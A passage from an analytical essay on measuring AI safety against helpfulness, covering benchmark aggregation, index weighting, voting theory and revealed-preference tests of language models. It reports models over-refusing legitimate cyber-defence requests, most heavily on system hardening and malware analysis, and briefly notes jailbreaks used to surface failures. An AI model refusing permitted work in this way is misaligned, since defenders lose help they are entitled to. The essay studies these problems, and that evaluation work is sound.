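The same rule can hide a loss. An honest fireworks technician got the calculation from o3 but doesn't get it from GPT-5. If the grader marks o3's answer unsafe, o3's helpfulness score excludes the help it gave the technician, and GPT-5's helpfulness score doesn't reflect the loss of that help, while the safety score shows only an improvement.

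OpenAI's test on 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity doesn't have this problem, because human reviewers compared the helpfulness of all the answers. Three to five outside reviewers judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the old model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%; the rest were ties. This is better evidence that the frontier moved, though OpenAI chose the prompts and ran the study.

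The new training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an AI grader judged that 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A simple count of unsafe answers would not have shown this, because a vague hint and a full recipe each count as one failure.

### One version, one setting and matched requests

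Two separate scores can show whether improving one objective worsened the other, but only if both scores describe the same system. If the supplier quoted A's safety score of 98 and B's helpfulness score of 90, the advertised chatbot would beat all five systems on those two objectives. The supplier could do this without falsifying either number, for example by testing safety after an update and reusing last month's helpfulness result.

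The setting matters for the same reason. In the Fortress table, Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher over-refusal score than o1 with thinking on and a higher risk score with thinking off, so it doesn't beat o1 on both measures in either setting. But an evaluator who took the risk score from the thinking-on setting (18.06) and the over-refusal score from the thinking-off setting (5.04) would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 beats o1 on both. The over-refusal margin is tiny, but the mistake would be just as easy to make with a larger one.

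A developer can avoid this by testing every setting. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. Similar curves for harmful compliance and over-refusal, before and after an update, would show how far the developer had moved along the old frontier and how far it had moved the frontier itself.

The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. GPT-4o judged the models trained by Li and colleagues on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and 129 ordinary prompts chosen to avoid harmful content. A model that refused everything that sounded dangerous could have done well on both sets. The matched requests in Fortress and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index make it harder for such a model to score well on both.

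Matching also has limits. A request about aspirin is easy to tell from one about a nerve agent, but a security defender may ask for exactly what an attacker wants. A model could therefore have almost no over-refusal on Fortress and still refuse many defenders' requests.

### Whether the fault lies in separation

People who favour separate scores reply that all these failures come from leaving out an objective. If the hospital tests both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, the program that refuses everything scores 100 on the first test and 0 on the second. The hospital can see from these two scores that it shouldn't buy the program, without combining them.

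They can also point out that combining the scores doesn't necessarily show what an improvement made worse. Li and colleagues report the average of helpfulness and harmlessness for each model. On the prompts in the table above, the model trained only for harmlessness averages 2.92 and the starting model 2.06. By that average, training the model to refuse most prompts was an improvement, but the two separate scores make the problem obvious.

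This reply works for over-refusal, because evaluators already know to look for it. It works less well for drawbacks that nobody has thought to measure. For example, a developer who trains against an over-refusal test may get a model that answers every harmless request vaguely, and the test won't detect this. *CyberDualEval* also measures the share of permitted requests that the model completes successfully, so an answer that doesn't work earns no credit. But someone had to notice the problem before adding that measurement, and until then a combined score would have missed it too.

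## Whether a combined score hides failures and builds in a value judgement

Critics of combined scores say that an average can hide serious failures, and that rankings based on it depend partly on choices unrelated to the systems. Suppose one chatbot scores 82 out of 100 on every question, and another scores 91 on 85% of questions and 31 on the rest. Both average 82, which hides the second chatbot's bad advice on 15% of questions.

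### Good advice on average

*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern like the second chatbot's. It tested how well 18 models advise people about digital privacy, safety and security. The 450 questions came from Reddit posts on nine topics, including scams, hacked accounts and harassment. Experts wrote a checklist for each question and gave each item between one and five points. An answer earned points for including the right facts, for avoiding listed mistakes and for good delivery. A language model then used the checklists to grade each model's five answers to each question.

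The average score was 82%, and the best model, GPT 5.0, averaged 87%. But 14% of the 40,500 answers scored below 65%, which is about one in seven, not the "one in ten" given in the paper's summary. The share of answers below 65% ranged from 7% for GPT 5.0 to 36% for Qwen 3.

Some of the worst advice was for people in danger from an abuser. When asked how to remove spyware from a phone, most models explained the technical steps but didn't warn that sudden removal could provoke the abuser to violence. One model suggested that someone hiding from an abuser could visit a shop in disguise, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". In answer to another question, models dismissed possible tracking by a stalker as mere intimidation.

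None of the 18 is a current flagship model, but newer versions within these families weren't reliably better. Scores changed by −3 to +2 points from one version to the next, except for Qwen, which gained 16.

Splitting the average by topic doesn't reveal the problem either. The harassment questions, which cover stalking and other abuse, averaged 82%, the same as the whole test. The lowest topic average was 77%, for questions about blocking, reporting and removing content, so an evaluator who looked only for the weakest topic would have told developers to work on that one.

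### Scores that would reveal the failures

Other ways of summarising the same answers separate the two invented chatbots easily:

| Summary | Steady chatbot | Uneven chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 82 | 82 |
| Lowest score | 82 | 31 |
| Average of the worst 10% of answers | 82 | 31 |
| Share of answers below 65 | 0% | 15% |

The lowest score shows that something went wrong but not how often, and a single grading error among a model's 2,250 answers could determine it. A *tail average*, such as the average of the worst 10%, would be much more stable because it would depend on 225 answers. Since 14% of all HelpBench answers scored below 65%, every answer in the worst tenth did too, and a tail average would have made these low scores obvious.

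But an answer can be dangerous without scoring badly. One HelpBench question is about Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, and the "bridges" that hide its use. The factual part of its checklist is worth 21 points. An answer that includes every required fact but also wrongly claims that governments can easily block all bridges loses three points and gets 86%. An empty answer gets 38%, because it avoids both listed mistakes. A tail average might miss the false claim even if it could get someone arrested.

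Applying a threshold before averaging solves this problem. Evaluators decide which mistakes disqualify an answer, and any answer that contains one scores zero. Artificial Analysis does this in two of the tests behind its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by general ability. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks in simulated apps, a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail. In FrontierCode 2.0, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any blocking check.

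A large average can hide even zeros. Suppose five of the 450 questions are about abusers, and a model's answers to them averaged 82% before the threshold was applied. If all five answers now get zero, the model's overall average falls by less than one point, so evaluators should also publish the number of disqualified answers. For the spyware question, this count would have been the clearest warning, provided the checklist treated the missing advice about violence as disqualifying. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that their checklists can't cover every misconception.

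Separate scores can hide failures in the same way, since each is usually an average over many questions.

### When delivery decides the ranking

HelpBench's overall score also combines different objectives, since it counts both accuracy and delivery. The table compares two of the models.

| | GPT 5.0 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts included | 85% | 88% |
| Listed factual mistakes made | 7% | 7% |
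| Good features of delivery present | 82% | 91% |
| Faults of delivery present | 14% | 34% |
| Overall score | 87% | 83% |

Qwen included more of the required facts than GPT 5.0 and made about as many factual mistakes, so GPT 5.0's four-point lead seems to come from having fewer delivery faults. Someone in distress may need a calm, focused answer and agree with this ranking, but someone who wants the most complete facts may prefer Qwen. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest user testing to find out how much each delivery criterion matters.

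The factual criteria also involve judgement. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* reports that models lost points for staying neutral when a user asked how to get around a platform's ban. The platform would probably agree with that penalty, but the user might not.

### What changes when the tests change

Version 5 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Even with equal weights, the total depends on how Artificial Analysis groups the tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, which gives a total of 26. If coding and science were one technical category and the three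 categories had equal weights, the same results would give 29.4.

The weights have also changed. In June, tests of agents counted for 34% of the index and general ability for 18%. By October, Artificial Analysis had gone back to four equal categories. In version 5, it also dropped four tests and added three that together carry 40% of the weight.

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, says that the best open model, meaning one that anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5, even though the open models hadn't become worse. The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its developer hadn't yet published its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Among models that people could already download, the best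 score was 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Artificial Analysis has good reasons to replace tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, because models' scores were too close to the top. It also gave more weight to unpublished questions so that developers couldn't game the index. According to IT之家, tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the weight in version 5. If some developers had trained their models on the public questions, the old gap was misleadingly small. But the new index also gives more weight to different kinds of work, so the change in the gap alone doesn't show how much gaming had narrowed the old one.

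Smaller revisions seem to matter less. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and updated one test in August, most rankings stayed the same.

The company also publishes six industry indices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, it uses US occupational data to weight skills by how often they appear in each field. In early November, the website of Artificial Analysis compared 15 selected models, and Opus 5.5 came first on all six indices. A buyer choosing the top model from that list didn't need to decide between the six sets of weights. (The list left out Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had taken first place on the main index on October 28.)

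The order below first place varied more. Claude Fable 5.1 came second in economics and seventh in healthcare, but in healthcare it was only a point behind the model in fourth place. In strategy and operations, the models ranked second to seventh all scored 58 after rounding. Such small differences in score aren't a good reason for a hospital to reject a model.

Frequency is also a questionable measure of importance. Patients may ask about appointments a hundred times as often as about overdoses, but a wrong answer about an overdose can kill someone.

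### Effort and cost behind the same score

A single model's rank can also vary widely with its effort setting. IT之家 reports that Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while its cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. It scored 58 at the highest setting and therefore about 35 at the lowest, just below the 36 reported for Claude Haiku 5.5. Replacing the tests also widened the gap between settings for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 20 points in version 4.3 to 29 in version 5.

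The index leaves out cost. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Claude Fable 5 but cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. In version 5, the costs of the ten best models ranged from $0.96 per task for GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis publishes these costs and plots them against the scores, so buyers can take them into account. But a hospital that looked only at the July ranking could have paid more than twice as much for one extra point.

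### Treating tests as voters

An evaluator might try to avoid weights by ignoring the size of the scores. The evaluator would rank the systems on each test, treat each ranking like a ballot in an election, and combine the rankings with a rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections that limits what any such rule can achieve.

Suppose there are at least three systems, and the rule must turn every possible set of test rankings into one overall ranking without cycles. It should also meet two conditions:

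- If every test ranks X above Y, X must be above Y overall.
- The overall order of X and Y must depend only on how each test orders those two, and not on where the tests place other systems.

Arrow proved that any rule that meets all these requirements must follow a single test. Whenever that test ranks one system above another, the overall ranking does too, even if every other test ranks them the opposite way.

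The *Borda count* is a reasonable rule that can fail. With three systems, each test gives two points to the system it ranks first, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose three tests rank the systems X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the first three tests | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the other two tests | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Y wins by 7 to 6. If Z leaves the market, X wins by 3 to 2, although X and Y still rank in the same order on each test. Z was below Y on all five tests, so nobody who relied on those tests had a reason to buy it. The supplier of Y could exploit this by entering a slightly worse copy of its own system.

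Comparing two systems at a time by majority vote avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. If three systems rank X, Y, Z on one test, Y, Z, X on a second, and Z, X, Y on a third, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two of the three tests.

### Why numerical scores need a common scale

Averaging the actual scores avoids both problems. X's and Y's averages don't depend on Z, and averages can't form a cycle. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because averaging uses more information than the rankings. But the average is meaningful only if a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another, or the evaluator can say how much more or less it is worth.

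Suppose X scores 80 and 40 on two tests, and Y scores 60 and 55. X has the higher average, by 60 to 57.5. If the second test's scores were doubled to fit a scale from 0 to 200, X would have 80 and 80, Y would have 60 and 110, and Y would have the higher average, by 85 to 80. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds for numerical scores if nobody can compare the scales.

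A common response is to rescale each test so that the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1, but this makes the result depend on other systems again. If a third system scores 50 and 0, the rescaled averages are 0.86 for X and 0.67 for Y. If it scores 0 and 40 instead, they are 0.50 for X and 0.88 for Y. X and Y both dominate the third system in either case, yet its scores determine whether X or Y ranks higher.

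Both problems arise in the Intelligence Index's use of AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Its results are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. To turn a rating into a score between 0 and 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. The test has a weight of 15%, so an extra 100 Elo points usually adds 0.75 points to the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same improvement would add 1.5 points, as though the test's weight had doubled. Elo ratings can also change when new models enter the comparison, so the index keeps the rating each model had when it was added.

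In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests within a benchmark disagreed about which models were better, the more the overall ranking shifted after changes that shouldn't have mattered. When the tests agree, the ranking is stable, but the evaluator could have learned nearly as much from one of them. Safety and helpfulness often rank systems in opposite orders, so a ranking based on both is likely to be sensitive to how the evaluator combines them.

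### Choices that no single weight describes

Even with comparable scales, the hospital has to decide how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. Some philosophers think such questions may have no exact answer. Two options are *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother.

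Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. Suppose the hospital's committee has no preference between A, with 98% safety and 70% helpfulness, and B, with 90% on both. The supplier then raises A's helpfulness to 71%. If A and B had been equally good, the improved A would now be better than B, so if the committee still has no preference, the two options weren't equal.

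No single weight can describe this committee's preferences. If safety has a weight of 5/7, A and B both score 90, but the improved A scores 90.3 and beats B. With any other weight, one of them already scores higher before the improvement.

The frontier doesn't identify hard choices either. A program that refuses every request is on it along with A and B, but the hospital would easily choose B over that program. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If both are objectives, neither option dominates the other, but nobody would find the choice hard. Two options that a buyer considers equally good can also both be on the frontier.

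Weighting goals in a combined score can make a value judgement look like a calculation. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, but nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear which risks. Researchers studying liver transplants instead simulated hundreds of policies for distributing organs, identified those that no other policy beat on one goal without doing worse on another, and left policymakers to choose between fewer deaths and fairer access.

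Defenders of combined scores reply that the hospital still has to buy something, and that if it buys B, it reveals that it ranks B at least as high as A. Wang answers that the theory of revealed preference assumes people can rank every pair of options. The committee might have chosen B by tossing a coin, and the purchase alone wouldn't show that.

A better argument for a complete ranking is that, without one, a series of swaps can leave the hospital with a worse system than it started with. Suppose the hospital owns A and swaps it for B because the committee prefers neither. The supplier then offers A with its helpfulness reduced to 69%. If the committee has no preference between B and this worse version of A, it may swap again. It can prevent this by never accepting a system that is worse than one it has already given up, but it then has to take its past choices into account.

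Evaluators can also keep combined scores but use a range of weights. Suppose the committee considers any weight on safety from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable, and prefers one system to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. A beats B only when the weight is above 0.714, so the committee has no preference. The improved A beats B only above 0.704, so the committee still has no preference, as the small-improvement test requires. It can still reject D, which scores lower than B at every weight. Wang also thinks that AI agents could learn to identify hard choices, and explores using an ensemble for this.

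A range of weights can also reflect ignorance. The committee may be unsure about safety's weight because it doesn't know how many harmful requests its chatbot will receive. Counting them for a month might narrow the range enough to settle the choice. Sartre's student, in contrast, could have known exactly how each option would affect his mother and the war effort and still found neither better.

Wang thinks people can resolve such choices by deliberating until they form a preference, but that some choices matter too little to need deliberation. The hospital could reasonably toss a coin between two chatbots that only book appointments. If the chatbots also answer questions about overdoses, patients could reasonably expect the committee to deliberate and explain its decision.

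## Whether an AI system's allocation can be measured

The chatbot with separate filters for medicine and cybersecurity was wasteful because its exchange rates in the two fields were 20 and 2, but those numbers were made up. To measure real exchange rates, evaluators need to see how a system's scores change when someone changes its setting, and ordinary benchmarks usually test only one setting.

### A test for exchange rates

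An evaluator could measure the two rates like this:

1. Choose the slices before looking at any results. Twenty slices make 190 pairs, so even if all the rates were equal, a test with a 5% error rate would wrongly flag nine or ten pairs.
2. Collect harmful requests in each slice, and match each one with a harmless request on the same topic.
3. Run the system on all of them at its normal setting and at a slightly looser one, changing nothing else.
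4. In each slice, divide the rise in harmless requests answered by the rise in harmful requests answered, and calculate an interval around the result.
5. Adjust for how many requests of each kind the slice really gets and how bad its harmful answers are, then compare the slices.

Suppose the evaluator uses 1,000 matched pairs in each slice and gets these results:

| | Medicine | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
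| Harmful requests answered, normal setting | 10 | 40 |
| Harmful requests answered, looser setting | 20 | 90 |
| Harmless requests answered, normal setting | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless requests answered, looser setting | 900 | 950 |
| Exchange rate | 100 ÷ 10 = 10 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1 |
| 95% interval | 5 to 19 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

If the looser setting adds a harmful answers and b harmless ones, and takes none away, an approximate interval runs from b/a divided by F to b/a multiplied by F, where

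F = e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

F depends mostly on the smaller of the two counts. In medicine a is only 10, so F is about 1.9. The medical rate is ten times the other, with an interval of about 5 to 21, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

With 100 pairs per slice and the same percentages, the looser medical filter would add one harmful answer and ten harmless ones. The intervals would then run from 1.3 to 78 in medicine and from 0.3 to 3.5 in cybersecurity. They overlap, and the interval for the ratio of the two rates starts just below 1, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the rates are equal.

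The fifth step can change the answer because a test with matched pairs has one harmless request for every harmful one, and real traffic doesn't. If users send twice as many harmless requests as harmful ones in both slices, the rates are 20 and 2, as in the earlier example. If they send 20 times as many in cybersecurity and twice as many in medicine, both rates are 20, and moving concessions between the filters gains nothing.

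Measurement also requires someone who can change the setting. A developer can loosen a filter slightly, but a customer usually can't. The customer could instead tell the model to be more or less cautious, but the resulting rate would apply to that instruction and might not match the filter's rate.

### Rare harms

The harms that evaluators worry about most may be too rare for a table like this. Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

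0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

At 95% confidence, the evaluator therefore can't exclude a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, the hospital chatbot that gets 1,000 harmful requests a day would give about ten harmful answers a day. In general, if n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

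An exchange rate is even harder to estimate, because the evaluator has to divide by the change in harm. Suppose a looser filter raises helpfulness by ten points and still gives no harmful answers in 300 trials. The increase in harm is probably no more than one point, so the exchange rate is probably at least 10, but the results don't set an upper limit. Two slices with these results could have true rates of 15 and 15,000.

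The evaluator needs about eight extra harmful answers to estimate a rate to within roughly a factor of two, even with plenty of harmless ones. Getting eight takes 8,000 harmful requests in each slice if loosening the filter adds one harmful answer per 1,000 harmful requests, and 800,000 if it adds one per 100,000. Running the same 30 requests ten times each doesn't count as 300 trials for this purpose, since it gives little information about other requests.

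Evaluators can get more failures by using jailbreaks, but these may affect some slices more than others. Suppose a jailbreak multiplies the extra harmful answers by 50 in medicine and by 5 in cybersecurity. The rates of 10 and 1 in the table would both become 0.2, so the results would no longer show the waste, even though it would remain in ordinary use.

### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

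*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides real data on the helpfulness half of this test. It analyses 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

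The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but the rate depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses in a system's setup) | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis (reading records of activity) | 0 |

These figures are probably too high. A program found the refusals by searching for set phrases, and it was meant to catch evasive and vague answers as well as flat refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but that figure combines all three kinds. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program counted 50%. If the program overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5%.

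The study's refusal rates can't show whether the models were too strict about hardening and should have moved some of their caution to log analysis. A refusal rate describes all the requests in a slice, while an exchange rate depends only on the requests whose answers would change. Suppose a slightly looser filter would give 20 more legitimate answers and 10 more harmful ones in hardening, and 10 more legitimate answers and 5 more harmful ones in incident response. Both exchange rates would be 2, although the models refuse hardening requests more than twice as often as incident response requests. In log analysis the models refused no requests, so loosening the filter would gain nothing. Tightening it might prevent no harm either, since few attackers need help reading a defender's logs.

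The comparison between models has the same gap. Claude refused 19.5% of the requests and Llama refused 6.6%, but the test included no harmful requests, so we can't tell from these figures whether Claude's higher refusal rate prevents any harm.

The results on wording give better grounds for suspecting waste. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned having permission, compared with 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When Campbell and colleagues had such requests rewritten without the mention of permission, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

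Mentioning the competition doesn't make a student's request more dangerous, so refusing it for that reason protects nobody from the student. But attackers also claim to have permission, and if they do so more often than defenders, some extra caution may be reasonable. An evaluator could settle this by adding requests from real attackers, with and without such claims. Until then, the study is most useful for choosing which slices to test first.

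### Choices under a changing budget

Economists can also check whether an allocation makes sense without measuring what each concession achieves. They look at how someone divides a budget as prices change, and ask whether any single set of priorities could explain all the choices.

Suppose an AI agent has $10 a day to spend on checking its own work, which consists of medical answers and code. Prices change from Monday to Tuesday:

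| | Price of a medical check | Price of a code check | The agent buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 medical, 4 code | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 medical, 2 code | $10 | $8 |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's checks and had $2 left for another code check. If more checks are better, Monday's choice implies that it prefers Monday's checks to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's choice implies the reverse. So no utility function that values extra checks is consistent with both choices.

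The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of several choices. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, states that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. (Concave means that extra units add less and less.)

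The theorem also gives a way to look for that function. For each choice t, we need a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every other choice s,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

For the agent, this requires

u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −2λ(Monday),

u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −2λ(Tuesday).

Adding the two lines gives 0 ≤ −2[λ(Monday) + λ(Tuesday)], which is impossible when both λs are positive.

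The *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, is a common score for the size of such contradictions. An alternative counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget, and the CCEI is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. The agent scores 0.8 because each day's alternative cost 80% of the budget. A consistent agent scores 1.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends tests like this for AI systems because they need no human judgement of the right answer, and suggests that one could test how a system divides its time between tasks. He also warns that a system can pass with terrible goals. An agent that spent its whole budget on code every day and never checked a medical answer would satisfy GARP.

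Passing the test doesn't identify the agent's priorities either. If the agent bought four medical checks and three code checks on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday, the other day's combination would cost $11 on each day. The choices wouldn't contradict each other, but the agent might value the two kinds of check equally or slightly favour either one.

### An early test on GPT

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran this test on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. In each of 25 tasks, the model divided 100 points between two goods at random prices. The goods were two risky investments, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each set of tasks 100 times and also tested 347 people.

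They then changed the presentation in two ways. In one version, they gave the number of points per unit instead of units per point, which left the budgets unchanged. In the other, the model picked from 11 options on the budget line. The table shows the average CCEI.

| Goods | People, standard wording | GPT, standard wording | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
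| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Itself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT was more consistent than people. Passing the test by chance was unlikely, since 99.9% of simulated subjects who chose at random violated GARP. But GPT's scores fell sharply when the wording changed and the prices didn't, while people's scores fell by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that when the format was unfamiliar, the model may have copied phrases common in its training data, such as those describing an equal split.

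An evaluator who used only the standard wording would have wrongly concluded that GPT had stable priorities. Later work hasn't removed this concern. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes language models as rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others. It also points out that Afriat's theory is about one agent with explicit budgets, while in tests of language models the prompt only stands in for a budget. GPT-3.5, for example, had no actual points to lose and received no tomatoes.

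### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used simpler choices to calculate exchange rates. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They fitted a utility to each outcome so that the larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more reliably the model chose the outcome with the higher utility. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

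To compare different quantities, the researchers fitted a curve for each good,

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of units. Suppose a model's curve for saving American lives is ln(N) and its curve for Japanese lives is ln(N) + 2.3. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This was roughly the rate they reported for GPT-4o. The same model might deny such a preference if someone asked it directly.

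Critics soon questioned the forced choice. A model that values two groups equally can't express that by answering "A" or "B", so a slight but steady lean towards one answer looks like a moral view. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint to a four-point scale without one. Answers on the four-point scale again produced a ranking of countries. Mazeika replied to another critic that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates. This consistency shows that the result isn't random noise, but a misleading question can also produce consistent answers.

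Expressing preferences in dollars doesn't make them stable either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that no single fixed utility function could reproduce models' average numerical judgements.

The main question for measuring allocation is whether these preferences affect how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced choices, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

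Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and presented each one as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the task and low in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

The entry with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with an interval from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferences made no detectable difference. But the models could do better work. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time. When it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the entry won 61.2% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no outcome attached.

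So a model can rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire without putting more effort into the ones it ranks higher. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model works harder on code than on medicine can't find out by asking which it prefers. The experiment measured only the quality of writing, so these preferences may still affect other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused.

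### Keeping a balance over long runs

Afriat's theorem assumes that the agent can always find something a little better to buy. Some goals instead have a target. For example, a system that controls a patient's insulin should keep blood sugar near a healthy level, because moving further from that level in either direction does harm.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta therefore distinguish two skills. One is keeping a quantity near its target, which biologists call *homeostasis*. The other is balancing several goals that have no upper limit but give diminishing returns. An agent with ten hours to divide between two research projects should usually work on both. If x hours on a project are worth ln(x + 1), five hours on each are worth 3.58 in total, while ten hours on one are worth 2.40.

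Suppose an agent manages two patients, each with a target reading of 100, and its penalty is the sum of the squared distances from that target. Readings of 100 and 120 give a penalty of 400, while two readings of 110 give 200. The average reading is 110 in both cases, so an evaluator who sees only the average can't tell which result is better.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models could keep such balances over many steps. The models saw the current numbers, chose an action and got a reward, again and again. There were four kinds of task:

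| Task | What the two models did |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near its target | Mostly succeeded |
| Keep two quantities near their targets | Often pushed one far too high, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Divide effort between two goals with diminishing returns | Often put everything into one goal, but did much better with a hint to balance |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One took too little and the other too much, though it never used up the resource |

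The failures usually came after a period of good behaviour, so the models seem to have understood the tasks. They also came well before the history of the run filled the models' context windows. Once a model had gone wrong, it usually didn't recover. In one case, a model raised its consumption by a larger amount at each step, even though the rewards showed that it had already consumed too much.

An agent's total allocation can hide the fact that it has stopped working on one of its goals. If an agent splits its effort equally between two goals for 70 steps and then puts everything into one for 30, the overall split is 65 to 35. An agent that kept a steady 65 to 35 split throughout would have the same total. To see the difference, an evaluator has to record the allocation at every step and let the run go on long enough for the change to appear.

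Pihlakas and his colleagues suspect that the models failed because they increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. A later abstract of *BioBlue* leaves open why this would happen only when there were several goals. The hint helped, which suggests that the models failed partly because they didn't realise they should balance the goals. The study covered just two models, and some runs succeeded to the end, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are in current systems.

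### What tokens and money show about priorities

Evaluators can see how many tokens a system uses on each task, and they might take this as a sign of what it values. One version of system B uses 70 cents' worth of tokens on a coding job and 10 cents' worth on a medical question, which looks like a strong preference for code.

Under some assumptions, the split of spending would show how much weight the developer gives each goal. Suppose the developer values x cents of coding effort at c × ln(x) and y cents of medical effort at m × ln(y), and has 80 cents to divide between one coding job and one medical question. The best split is proportional to c and m, so a split of 70 to 10 would mean the developer gives coding seven times the weight of medicine. But this depends on the logarithms. If the medical question gains nothing from more than 10 cents of work, a developer who cared far more about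 medicine would still spend only 10 cents on it.

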